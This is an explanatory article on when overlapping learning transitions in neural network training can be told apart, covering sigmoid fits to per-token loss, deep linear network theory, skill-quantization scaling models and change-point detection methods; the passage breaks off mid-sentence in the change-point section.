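# When overlapping transitions in neural network training can be told apart

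## What counts as a transition in training, and what does it mean to identify one?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. At each step of training, a computer runs the network on a batch of examples and measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. This measure is called the loss, and the computer shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and its loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls. A training run consists of thousands or millions of steps, and over most of them the average loss declines smoothly.

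The model's abilities do not all grow at that smooth pace. Language models learn to copy first, then to perform simple string operations and extract facts, and later to do multistep arithmetic. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that this order is consistent across models. Models acquire some of these abilities within a short part of the run, but it is hard to identify each acquisition as a separate event from the run's saved records.

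A transition marks a boundary between two periods of a model's development. Knowing when it happened narrows down which of several hundred saved copies to open when checking for a new ability. Dates can also help explain abilities. If an ability and an internal structure appear at the same point in training, that is some evidence that the structure produces the ability, and *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) cites several studies that argue this way. But the argument depends on precise dating, because when two transitions overlap, timing alone can't show which structure produces which ability.

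### The record a run leaves

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. Checkpoints of large models take up a lot of storage, so developers save them at only a small fraction of steps. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the open Pythia language models come with 154 checkpoints up to step 143,000, spaced 1,000 steps apart after a denser start. The Allen Institute for AI has published 267 for one of its models, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). Researchers who train small models themselves can measure much more often. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra measured a 9-million-parameter model every 20 steps as it learned to add three-digit numbers.

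A training trajectory is a sequence of measurements over successive checkpoints, and four kinds are common. The smallest record is the average loss, a single number per checkpoint. The second is the per-token loss, which gives each token in a fixed test set its own curve. The third is the model's full outputs on fixed inputs, meaning every probability it assigns and not only the one for the correct token. Essential dynamics uses these outputs. It is a form of principal-component analysis that *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) adapted from molecular biology and neuroscience. The fourth is the weights, from which one can recompute the other three. Each of the first three records omits information that the next one contains, and a change that is obvious in one record may be absent from another.

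### Transitions and stages

A transition is a change in the model concentrated in a limited stretch of training. It has a centre, a width and a size. The usual template is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1:

g(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − c)/s))

Here t is training time, c is the centre, where the curve has completed half its rise, and s is the width. The rise from 10 to 90 percent takes about 4.4 times s. For a transition of width 500 steps, this rise takes about 2,200 steps, or two to three checkpoints on the regular Pythia grid.

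Kangaslahti and colleagues date a transition by its moment of greatest acceleration, where the slope increases fastest, rather than by its centre. On a rising sigmoid with scale parameter s, that moment comes about 1.3 s before the centre, so two analysts can agree completely about an event and still report different dates for it.

A stage is a stretch of training between two boundaries, during which the model undergoes one kind of development. (Developers also use the word for phases of the training recipe, as when the Allen Institute divides a run into a "stage 1" and a "stage 2" with different data, but the model need not change in kind when the recipe does.) In some runs, transitions are the boundaries between stages. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes a small model that produced short fragments until about step 230, reorganised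 within some twenty steps, and then formed complete words. Several separate measures shifted together in all five random seeds.

Other definitions put the transition in the middle of a stage. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) places stage boundaries at plateaus in the local learning coefficient (LLC), an estimate of model complexity, so each change falls between two boundaries. Some changes have no boundary between them. The small transformers in *In-Context Algebra* (2025) went through the same sequence of drops and plateaus in every seed while they learned to copy, but their later abilities developed gradually and together. A method that identifies stages therefore does not necessarily identify transitions, or vice versa.

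How far two transitions overlap depends on the separation ratio, which is the distance between their centres divided by their width. Two transitions that are each 500 steps wide, with centres 1,500 steps apart, have a ratio of 3. Some researchers plot training against the step count and others against its logarithm, which changes every distance and width. The ratio is more practical than a distance in steps because it is nearly the same on both axes when the transitions are short compared with the training already done. Switching to the logarithm then shrinks the distance and the width by nearly the same factor.

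### The observation model

One equation connects transitions to the record:

y(t) = b + Σₖ aₖ g((t − cₖ)/sₖ) + noise

In this form, g(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The measurement y at time t is a baseline b, plus a sum over transitions, plus noise. Each transition k contributes aₖ times a step-like curve centred at cₖ with width sₖ. If y is a loss, aₖ is a single number, negative when the transition lowers the loss. If y is a long list of outputs, aₖ is a list of the same length, with a direction as well as a size. For example, one transition might change the predictions for dates and another the predictions for closing brackets.

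The best evidence that the model is reasonable for language comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, tracked the loss of individual tokens in a fixed validation set, and fitted one sigmoid to each. They call the fitted centre the token's learning time. The typical token sat on a high plateau, dropped over a limited interval and settled on a lower plateau. Differentiating a sigmoid turns it into a pulse,

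(a / 4s) · sech²((t − c) / 2s)

where sech is the reciprocal of the hyperbolic cosine. The pulse peaks at the centre, and the area under it equals the size of the transition. The rate at which the average loss falls is then the average of all the tokens' pulses.

Wang and colleagues use the sigmoid as a convenient way to extract the main event from a noisy curve, without claiming that learning follows a logistic law. Because some tokens get worse during training, they let the fitted size take either sign. Their fitted curves add up to something very close to the measured validation loss, but errors on single tokens can cancel in the sum, so this is a weaker check on the fit for any one token. A token whose loss falls in two steps would still receive a single learning time.

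### Exact identifiability and resolvability

Statisticians separate two questions about identifying the transitions in this equation, one about the model and one about the data. For the first, *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as identifiable if different settings of its parameters always yield different probability distributions for the observations. Here the parameters are the baseline and the sizes, centres and widths of the transitions. Exact identifiability means that unlimited or noise-free data would always distinguish two different sets of transitions.

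Some failures of exact identifiability are trivial. Preston and colleagues give the example of a sum of two exponentials with different decay rates, where exchanging the rates leaves the curve unchanged. Exchanging the labels of two sigmoids also leaves their sum unchanged, and listing transitions in order of their centres removes the ambiguity. The failure is more serious when two transitions share both centre and width, because their contributions merge into one sigmoid of size a₁ + a₂, and infinitely many pairs of sizes give that total. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) makes the general point that additional data cannot repair this kind of failure under a fixed measurement scheme. Extra checkpoints or less noisy measurements therefore will not separate the two sizes, and one has to measure a different quantity.

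Transitions are resolvable if an analyst can recover them from the limited, noisy measurements available. The statistical literature calls this practical identifiability, but *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) notes that the term has no universally accepted definition. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, propose a clear definition that requires a finite confidence interval for every estimated parameter. This is lenient for dating events in training, since an interval of 40,000 steps is finite but useless to someone choosing a checkpoint.

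In principle, more data can fix a failure of resolvability. In a training run, that can mean more test examples, repeated runs with other seeds, or more checkpoints, though getting a checkpoint that the developer didn't save requires training again. Even without noise, the number of checkpoints limits how many transitions a curve can determine. Each transition has three unknowns, so a single average-loss curve measured at Pythia's 154 checkpoints could determine at most 51 transitions.

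Whether a change is important is a separate issue from both. Statisticians measure the energy of an abrupt change as the size of the jump relative to the noise, multiplied by the square root of the effective number of observations around it. A new punctuation habit could easily have more energy than a rare but important skill. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues identified a final stage in their language model's training, from step 17,000 to step 50,000, in which they found no significant change in structure or behaviour. Hoogland and colleagues also warn of the reverse, developments too small to show up in the LLC curve. The purpose of the analysis also matters, because someone who only wants to forecast the average loss can safely treat two close transitions as one, while someone who wants to link an ability to a mechanism cannot.

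### Two equal transitions

A small calculation shows how these notions differ. Suppose two transitions have equal size, each of width s, with centres a distance d apart and t = 0 halfway between them. The rate of change is the sum of two equal pulses, and we want to know when this sum has two peaks.

The sum is symmetric, so its slope at the midpoint is zero, and the second derivative there decides the matter. If it is positive the midpoint is a dip between two peaks; if it is negative the midpoint is itself a peak. Write u = (t − c)/2s for the scaled distance from a centre. Differentiating sech² u twice with respect to u gives

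sech² u · (4 − 6 sech² u)

which vanishes where sech² u = 2/3. Because tanh² u = 1 − sech² u, this is the point where tanh u = 1/√3, or u ≈ 0.658. The midpoint lies d/2 from either centre, so u there has magnitude d/4s for both pulses, and the two second derivatives are equal. The dip exists only if d/4s exceeds 0.658, that is, if

d > 2s · ln(2 + √3) ≈ 2.63 s

At any smaller distance the rate of change has a single peak, and the two transitions look like one.

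The threshold depends on the shape of the step. For two equal normal curves, *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition* (2016) uses the same second-derivative argument to show that two peaks appear once the centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The sigmoid's pulse has a standard deviation of about 1.81 s, so its threshold is only 1.45 standard deviations.

Crossing the threshold also doesn't make the events easy to see. At a separation ratio of 3, the dip is only about 2 percent lower than the peaks, and noise of that size would hide it. At a ratio of 4, it is about 22 percent lower. With a width of 500 steps and a checkpoint every 1,000, a ratio of 3 leaves one or two checkpoints between the centres, too few to trace a dip of any depth.

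Below the threshold, two transitions are harder to tell apart, but a fit can still find both with enough precise measurements. At a ratio of 2, a single sigmoid about 1.2 times as wide differs from the two-transition curve by at most 0.8 percent of the total change at any moment. If the noise is larger than that and there are few checkpoints, an analyst has little reason to prefer two transitions over one.

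Astronomers met the same problem with double stars. The optical version of the calculation above is Sparrow's criterion. *Spatial resolution, noise and information in the computational-imaging era* (2019) defines it as the separation at which the dip between two blurred points just disappears. In *Algorithmic Foundations for the Diffraction Limit*, Chen and Moitra (2020) quote the physicist Richard Feynman's objection that careful enough measurement of the light can prove there are two sources even when they are closer together than such limits. They illustrate this by comparing a single source with two sources separated by a tenth of Abbe's limit, a standard resolution limit. The two patterns look alike with few photons but become distinguishable as the number of photons grows.

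*A mathematical theory of super-resolution and two-point resolution* (2022) points out that the classical criteria for resolving two sources concern only the number of sources, not whether their positions can be recovered stably. Similarly, an analyst of a training run may have good evidence that two things happened around step 10,000 but little evidence of which came first. Anyone matching an ability to a structure needs to know when each one happened.

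## How do many sharp transitions add up to a smooth loss curve?

A network's average loss can fall smoothly even when the network learns each thing in a sudden transition, provided the transitions happen at different times. Theorists first showed this for networks simple enough to solve exactly. The solutions also give the width and spacing of the transitions, which determine how much they overlap.

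### The modes of a deep linear network

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear functions that normally separate layers. It multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, so a single matrix could compute the same function. Its training is still nonlinear, because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the other layers. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solved the training equations for such a network with one hidden layer.

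Their solution splits the data into modes. A mode pairs one pattern in the inputs with one pattern in the outputs, and its strength a measures how closely the two go together in the training set. (Formally, a is a singular value of the input-output correlation matrix.) If the inputs are uncorrelated and the initial weights line up with the modes, the modes do not affect each other during training. Let u be the strength with which the network currently represents a mode. Under gradient descent with a small learning rate η,

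du/dt = 2ηu(a − u)

Growth is slow at first because the weights in both layers are close to zero, and each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights. It is fastest when u reaches half of a, and it stops as u approaches a. Solving the equation gives a logistic curve,

u(t) = a / (1 + (a/u₀ − 1) e^(−2ηat))

where u₀ is the value of u at the start. This is a sigmoid of size a, with

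width s = 1/(2ηa) and centre c = L · s, where L = ln(a/u₀ − 1)

L is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of the mode's strength to its initial value. A mode twice as strong is therefore learned in about half the time, and its transition is half as wide. The mode's share of the squared error is proportional to (a − u)², which falls fastest about 0.7 s before the centre, so the transition appears slightly earlier in the loss than in u.

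The separation ratio of two modes follows directly. Let their strengths be a₁ and a₂, with a₁ the larger, and treat L as the same for both. The distance between the centres is (L/2η)(1/a₂ − 1/a₁). Dividing by the width of the weaker mode, 1/(2ηa₂), gives

separation ratio ≈ L(1 − a₂/a₁)

Suppose the strengths are about 1,000 times the initial value, so that L is 6.9. The centres then lie about 3.5 widths apart if the weaker mode has half the strength of the stronger, but only 0.7 widths apart if it has 90 percent. L is slightly larger for the stronger mode, which lowers these distances to about 3.1 and 0.6 widths. By the two-peak threshold of 2.63, two peaks appear only if the weaker mode has less than about 62 percent of the stronger one's strength. This threshold is only a rough guide here because the widths differ.

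The formula doesn't depend on the learning rate, so slower training stretches the whole curve without separating the modes. Smaller initial weights do separate them, but only logarithmically. Raising the ratio for the two modes at 90 percent to 2.63 would require an L of about 26, which means an initial value some 260 billion times smaller than the final strength. In a network of this kind, the data and the initial weights determine the overlap before training begins.

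Saxe and colleagues checked the formula against simulations. The training set had 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. They set u₀ to one millionth. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves reasonably well, although competition between modes delayed learning somewhat. A nonlinear network also came close to the predicted curves on this task, but they caution that such agreement probably depends on the problem.

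### Skills with power-law frequencies

A network with a few well-separated modes has a loss curve with visible steps. The steps blur together when there are many modes with a wide range of strengths. In language, strengths probably vary partly because some patterns occur in every paragraph and others once in a million pages.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on this idea. They proposed that networks learn indivisible skills, or "quanta", each of which a network either has or lacks, and that it learns the most useful ones first. The frequency with which text calls on the k-th skill is proportional to k^−(α+1), with α a positive constant. If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it, the loss left to remove after n skills is proportional to the total frequency of the skills still missing:

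Σ_{k>n} k^−(α+1) ≈ n^−α / α

If the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the network finishes learning skill n at a time proportional to n^(α+1). Substituting this into the sum gives a loss that falls as t^(−α/(α+1)), which is a smooth power law even though the network learns each skill in a sudden jump.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on multitask sparse parity, a task whose input is a string of bits. One part of the string identifies a subtask, and the network must output whether the sum of a few particular bits in the other part is odd or even. The frequencies of the 500 subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss declined smoothly. For this α the theory gives an exponent of about 0.29, so ten times as much training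 should roughly halve the loss.

The evidence from language was weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients in a small Pythia model, using the clusters as a stand-in for skills. Cluster sizes fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with the theoretical value of −1.08, and they put the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more. They also found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, and they suggest this is because those tokens draw on several skills. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

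In this theory, each quantum is learned all at once, so its transition has no width. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, gave the transitions a width by writing the strength of each skill as a product of two trainable parameters, as in a two-layer linear network. Each skill then follows the logistic curve above, with its frequency in place of the mode's strength, and the average loss has the same exponent as in the quantization model. They calibrated a single constant on a two-layer nonlinear network that learned one skill, then used it to predict when a network trained on five skills would learn each one. The predicted times were about right, but the real network took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill. Several hidden neurons contributed to the same skill, and each followed a sigmoid with its own timing. So even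 when an experimenter defines the skills in advance, one skill can produce several transitions.

Nam and colleagues also show that if the initial strengths are small enough, the network finishes one skill before it begins the next, which they call stage-like training. If a skill counts as begun at 5 percent of its final strength and finished at 95 percent, and α = 0.6, their formulas show how small the initial strengths must be. For the most frequent skill to finish before the second begins, its initial strength must be about 350 times smaller than its final strength. For the second to finish before the third begins, the factor is about 12,000, and for the tenth and eleventh it is about 6 × 10¹⁶. The factor grows because neighbouring skills become more similar in frequency down the list. Any realistic initialisation therefore gives separate stages for the first few skills and overlapping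 transitions for the rest.

### Small steps and overlapping steps

In these models, the loss curve can look smooth for two reasons. In the quantization model, the jumps are instantaneous and never overlap, but they become very small. Nam and colleagues calculate that the k-th skill removes about α/k of the remaining loss. With α = 0.4, the hundredth skill removes 0.4 percent, which is invisible on an ordinary plot but measurable with enough test data and checkpoints. Once the transitions have widths, the later ones also overlap, and separating them takes far more precision, even though the plot looks much the same.

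Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved, without assuming in advance that the skills are independent, that ordinary training can produce small, sharp steps. In their setting, a two-layer "student" network learns from random inputs to imitate a "teacher" network with many neurons. The student learns each teacher neuron at its own time, which is earlier for stronger neurons and also depends on how well the student's initial weights match that neuron. It goes from almost no progress on a neuron to learning it nearly completely in an interval that becomes negligible, compared with the wait before it, as the number of input dimensions grows. The theorem bounds the loss between two staircase-shaped curves that nearly coincide.

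If the strength of the p-th teacher neuron is proportional to p^−β, with β above 1/2, the loss staircase follows a power law in time with exponent (1 − 2β)/β, until the student runs out of neurons. With β = 1, the loss is inversely proportional to time. The power law requires many neurons whose strengths differ widely. Ren and colleagues point out that when the strengths differ only by constant factors, the learning times are too close together to add up to a power law.

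Their teacher neurons are unrelated to each other, whereas many skills in language build on others. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, therefore let the difficulty of a skill depend on which skills the network has already learned. In their theory, the time to acquire a skill is proportional to this difficulty divided by the share of examples that require the skill. They trained a network on 64 parity tasks of similar difficulty and different frequency. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times broader than the drop for the median task. The network generally learned more frequent tasks first, but the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, so frequency did not fully determine the order.

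In another experiment, each of 32 tasks combined a private parity with one shared with other tasks. The loss on one of these tasks dropped when the network learned the private parity, paused near half a bit, and dropped again when it learned the shared one. Minniti and colleagues also looked for skills in a small transformer that learned to write numbers as English words. They recovered 13 candidate skills from its checkpoints, but three developed almost entirely within the first saved interval, so the checkpoints cannot show which of the three came first. Minniti and colleagues have not tested the theory on natural language.

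Theories of discrete skills also disagree about how learning one skill affects the next. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with a "Domino model", in which learning one skill sets off the next. If skill frequency falls faster than 1/rank, the quantization model predicts that loss falls more steeply with parameters than with training steps, while the Domino model predicts equal exponents for both. The paper finds that equal exponents are closer to published measurements, but does not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling. An analyst could fit a smooth loss curve with either model and reach different conclusions about how the underlying transitions depend on each other.

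### Smooth curves without transitions

A power-law loss curve can also arise without bursts. Language models use softmax to turn raw scores into probabilities. When the right answer is nearly certain, the scores must keep growing to bring its probability closer to 1, and the gradient shrinks as they grow. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) reduces this to a one-layer network with a softmax and cross-entropy loss. When the target probabilities are sharply peaked, the loss falls with training time t as t^(−1/3), even though the data contain no power law.

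*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) derives the same exponent from the softmax inside a transformer's attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The losses of real language models followed the one-third law, and late in training the attention heads, more than the output layer, kept sharpening at the corresponding rate. This explanation is a serious rival to the quantization model, which also gives 1/3 when α = 0.5, so the exponent can't be used to tell them apart.

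A power-law loss curve also doesn't show that skill frequencies follow a power law. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) calculated loss curves for features whose frequencies decline exponentially or linearly with rank. Both curves were very close to power laws, with fitted exponents of about 0.98 and 1.98 where the theory gave 1 and 2. The average loss therefore can't be used to determine whether it combines many transitions, which requires measurements on individual tokens or tasks.

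### One sigmoid per token

Wang, Yang and colleagues made such measurements in their June 2026 study of more than 110 language-model training runs, with up to 6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. They wanted to distinguish three possible sources of the power law: the optimiser and its schedule, tokens whose individual losses each follow a power law, and tokens that the model learns at different times. They compared the same tokens across three runs with different random seeds and found that a given token's loss tended to drop at a similar time and in a similar way in each run, which counts against optimiser noise as the main cause.

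The study turns the third explanation into an equation. Shifting the pulse of each token's fitted sigmoid so that its centre is at zero, and averaging over all tokens, gives a shared pulse h. The learning-time spectrum p(c) is the distribution of learning times, and tells how many tokens have a learning time near c. If the pulses are all alike, the rate r(t) at which the average loss falls is approximately

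r(t) ≈ ∫ p(c) h(t − c) dc

This operation is a convolution. It takes each token's learning time from the spectrum, places a copy of the shared pulse there, and adds up the copies. The pulse has the shape of a typical drop.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into 40 bins by learning time and compared the average pulse in each bin. The pulses were very similar once centred. The learning times were spread widely, and their frequency declined over training roughly as a power law. The convolution of this distribution with the shared pulse closely matched the measured rate of loss decrease.

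They repeated the analysis on two other axes. For the data axis, they trained a 290-million-parameter model 50 times, on budgets of 1 to 35 billion tokens. For the model axis, they trained 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. They took the best validation loss at each budget or size and fitted every token's loss as a function of the amount of data or the computation per token. The reconstruction again followed the measured slope closely. In smaller tests with a 19-million-parameter model, across several data mixtures and two tokenizers, it accounted for 95.5 to 98.8 percent of the variance in the slope. However, only the step axis concerns events within a training run. A drop on the model axis means only that larger models predict a token better than smaller ones.

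### How much of the agreement comes from the fitting?

A fitted sigmoid always has a centre, whether or not the curve contains a step. If a token's loss declines gradually over the whole run, the fit produces a very wide sigmoid with a learning time somewhere in the middle. That time marks roughly where the loss declined, even though no transition happened there. Wang and colleagues argue against gradual decline mainly from representative trajectories, many chosen for their strong signal. A more demanding test would fit both a step and a gradual curve to every token and count how often the step fits better. Others can run this test because Wang and colleagues have released the loss trajectories of a million tokens.

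The way pulses are calculated and compared can also make them look similar. Pulses calculated from fitted sigmoids all have the same sech² form and can differ only in height and width. Using the raw losses avoids this, but aligning noisy curves at their steepest point creates a peak in the average even where there was no step. Cosine similarity can be a lenient measure too, since two sech² pulses score 0.91 even if one is twice as wide as the other. Wang and colleagues compared seven kinds of text and found that the average pulse for each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall average, but the medians are more informative. For every kind of text, the median drop size was within 5 percent of the median over all tokens, and the median sharpness was within 16 percent.

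When the spectrum is much broader than the pulse, the convolution has nearly the shape of the spectrum, so a rectangular pulse of the same area would fit almost as well. The spectrum also comes from the same losses whose average it reconstructs. If learning times mark where each token's loss falls, a count of learning times should resemble the rate at which the average falls. The match could still have failed if, for instance, tokens with late learning times had much larger drops, because p(c) counts every token equally. The match therefore does show that the size of a drop has little to do with its timing.

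A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence that the steps are real. Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on arithmetic problems with 23 possible answers, so a model that only guesses has a loss of about 3.1 on each. The loss on most problems stayed near this level, then fell to near zero within a limited interval. When all difficulty levels were equally common, the average loss fell almost in a straight line, with no clear power law. This confirms that the mix of difficulties can determine the shape of the curve in a task where each problem has one correct answer and there is little else to learn.

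They also used learning times to guide training. During continued training of a language model, they gave more weight to text with many tokens due to be learned in the next stretch, and validation loss fell 11 percent faster. On the arithmetic task, the model reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner when problems near their learning time got extra weight. More problems were learned early, but the pulses were no taller. Learning times therefore help predict when an example is useful. This may be true even if learning doesn't happen in steps, because a second policy for language models, which predicted future improvement by fitting smooth power laws to the loss on each text sample, gave a speedup of about 12 percent.

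Measured transitions do not clearly widen with learning time, as the solvable models predict they should. In a deep linear network the centre of a transition is L times its width, so a mode learned at step 100,000 has a transition about ten times as wide as one learned at step 10,000. The same holds for the skills in Nam and colleagues' model. But Wang and colleagues found pulses of similar shape at early and late learning times, and in the arithmetic task the sharpness of a drop showed no strong trend with its timing. Either token learning does not follow these models, or the fitting is biased towards transitions of a typical width. If late transitions really are narrow, they overlap much less than the models imply and are easier to tell apart.

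Even if every token has a real step, the model as a whole doesn't have to learn in stages. The learning-time spectrum in the language model is broad and continuous, so some tokens are in transition at almost every point in training. The model learns code tokens later on average than tokens from books and papers, but their learning times overlap. A boundary between stages for the whole model would appear in the spectrum as a gap several pulse widths long or a distinct cluster of learning times, and a smooth power law has neither.

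## How close together can change points lie and still be detected?

Comparing a measurement's level before and after a checkpoint tests directly for a boundary there, which the learning-time spectrum doesn't do. A time at which the level jumps is called a change point, and statisticians have worked out in detail how close together change points can lie before noise hides them.

The usual model has n measurements, one per checkpoint:

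Yᵢ = μᵢ + σεᵢ

The level μ is constant within a stage and jumps at each change point. The noise has standard deviation σ and is independent across checkpoints. Each jump is equivalent to a sigmoid of width zero, so the separation ratio is infinite for any two transitions and no longer measures how hard they are to tell apart. That difficulty depends instead on the number of checkpoints between the jumps and the size of the jumps relative to the noise.

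Without noise, two jumps could be told apart whenever at least one checkpoint lay between them, and would merge into one otherwise. Noise can make even jumps separated by checkpoints hard to tell apart. Limits from this model are optimistic for real training runs, where changes are gradual, noise is correlated and checkpoints are unevenly spaced. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2024), in *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem*, point out that a method that does badly in this simple setting is unlikely to do well in a harder one.

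### The CUSUM statistic

Suppose an analyst suspects a change after a particular checkpoint and has a window of data around it, with n₁ checkpoints before the suspected change and n₂ after. The CUSUM statistic (short for "cumulative sum") compares the averages on the two sides. An average of n₁ measurements has variance σ²/n₁, so the difference between the two averages has variance σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). Dividing the difference by its standard deviation gives

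C = (average after − average before)/σ · √(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂))

If nothing changes within the window, C follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 2 in magnitude about 5 percent of the time. If the level jumps by Δ at the suspected point and nowhere else in the window, the average value of C is (Δ/σ) · √(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)). For a jump of one noise standard deviation, 20 checkpoints on each side give an average of 3.2. For the same jump with only 5 checkpoints on one side, the average stays below √5, or about 2.2, however many checkpoints are on the other side.

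The analyst rarely knows where to look, so they calculate C for every possible split and take the largest magnitude. Even when there is no change, this maximum is larger than a typical value of C. Jang and Walther (2024), in *Fast and Optimal Changepoint Detection and Localization using Bonferroni Triplets*, relate the problem to the well-known fact that the largest of N independent standard normal values lies close to √(2 ln N). A scan that covers more places therefore needs a higher threshold.

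### Finding several changes

Binary segmentation repeats this scan. It finds the split with the largest C in the whole series, cuts the series there if C exceeds the threshold, and then searches each part until no split does. The method is fast and simple, but each search tests for a single change, and several changes can make one another hard to detect. *Nonparametric Detection of Multiple Location-Scale Change Points via Wild Binary Segmentation* (2021) illustrates this with a series that changes at times 100, 110 and 120.

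Nearby changes in opposite directions can partly cancel in C. Suppose a measurement rises by Δ for 10 checkpoints in the middle of a 154-checkpoint run and then returns to its old level. The best split of the whole series gives an average C of 0.76 Δ/σ, because the brief rise hardly moves the average of the long stretch that contains it. A window that ends when the rise ends gives 2.96 Δ/σ, almost four times as much. Loss curves are less prone to this cancellation, since most of their changes are drops, which reinforce each other in C. Even so, binary segmentation often misplaces changes when a search interval contains more than one, according to *Data segmentation algorithms* (2020).

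*Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection* (2014) introduced the remedy of calculating C on many randomly chosen intervals. Some of these are likely to contain just one change with plenty of data around it, so the method can detect smaller jumps and more closely spaced changes. *Detecting possibly frequent change-points* (2018) rates it among the best methods for series with a small or moderate number of changes. A moving-sum procedure instead slides a window of fixed length along the series. It tends to locate changes better than binary segmentation but is worse at establishing that any change occurred.

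Penalised least squares takes a different approach and fits all the changes at once. It looks for the step function that minimises

squared error + β · (number of changes)

Without the penalty β, the best fit would put a change at every checkpoint. Verzelen, Fromont and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization*, show that deleting one change from a fit raises the squared error by exactly σ²C², where C is calculated on the two stages that the change separated. A change therefore stays in the fit only if C² exceeds β/σ², so choosing a penalty also sets a threshold for C. The Schwarz (or Bayesian) information criterion sets β = 2σ² ln n, which gives a threshold of √(2 ln n). Akaike's criterion sets β = 4σ², which gives a threshold of 2. Noise alone exceeds that threshold at about one split in twenty, and Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz say that Akaike's criterion often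 substantially overestimates the number of changes in practice.

Some penalties also depend on how the changes are spaced. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz observe that two well-known penalties, the modified Bayesian criterion and minimum description length, penalise clustered changes less than evenly spread ones. Verzelen and colleagues propose a penalty that does the opposite, adding 2 ln(n/length) for each stage so that shorter stages are penalised more. An analyst using these different penalties on the same data could reach different conclusions about whether a run has one boundary or two close together.

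A series of 154 checkpoints has about 10⁴⁶ possible segmentations, but dynamic programming finds the best one without checking them all. Suppose F(t) is the lowest penalised cost for the first t checkpoints. If the last change before t comes after checkpoint k, the lowest cost is F(k), plus the squared error of treating checkpoints k + 1 to t as one stage, plus β. F(t) is the minimum of this sum over k. Calculating F(t) for each checkpoint in order requires the squared errors of only about 12,000 possible stages.

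The PELT algorithm ("pruned exact linear time"), from *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011), shortens the search further without changing the answer. If F(k) plus the error of a single stage from k + 1 to t exceeds F(t), then at any later time a last change at t will give a lower total than a last change at k, so the algorithm can discard k. *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (2014) explains that the computing time then grows in proportion to n if the number of changes does too, and in proportion to n² at worst. The speed doesn't matter for 154 checkpoints, but it helps with small models that researchers measure at every step.

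Multiscale tests calculate C over windows of many lengths and adjust the threshold to the length. Jang and Walther's version reports a set of intervals and guarantees, with a chosen confidence such as 95 percent, that every one of them contains a change. If four of the intervals don't overlap, an analyst can conclude with the same confidence that the training run had at least four changes. The test can't set an upper limit on the number, because a run can always contain further changes too small to detect.

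### Energy and the detection threshold

The energy of a change point is the average magnitude of C in the largest window that contains no other change:

E = (|Δ|/σ) · √(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the distances to the previous and next changes, or to the ends of the series. For a change with r checkpoints on each side, the energy is E = (|Δ|/σ) · √(r/2), so doubling the jump |Δ| increases it as much as quadrupling r.

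For a series with at most one change, Verzelen and colleagues found that a change needs an energy of about √(2 ln ln n) before any method can detect it, which is about 1.8 for 154 checkpoints. The threshold is this low because splits at similar distances from an end of the series give strongly correlated values of C, so only about ln n of the possible positions count as separate tests. For a change well away from both ends, the required energy doesn't grow with n.

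With several changes, a short stage of r checkpoints could lie in any of about n/r separate places, and in each place there is a nearly independent chance that noise will look like such a stage. The threshold therefore rises to about √(2 ln(n/r)). Verzelen and colleagues prove that below this level no test can reliably distinguish a series with one such short stage from a series with no changes.

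The claim that no procedure can do better applies to the worst case. At energies below the threshold, every test has some arrangement of changes for which its false-alarm and miss probabilities add up to nearly 1, about the same as for a coin toss. A weak change in a particular run may still be detectable. The theorem also assumes that the analyst has only the series. An analyst who already knows which checkpoint to check, perhaps because an ability appeared there in a separate test, needs to calculate C only once and can use a threshold of 1.96 for a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

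Verzelen and colleagues left the exact constant for several changes open. Jang and Walther settled it by showing that, to find m particular changes, each must have an energy of about

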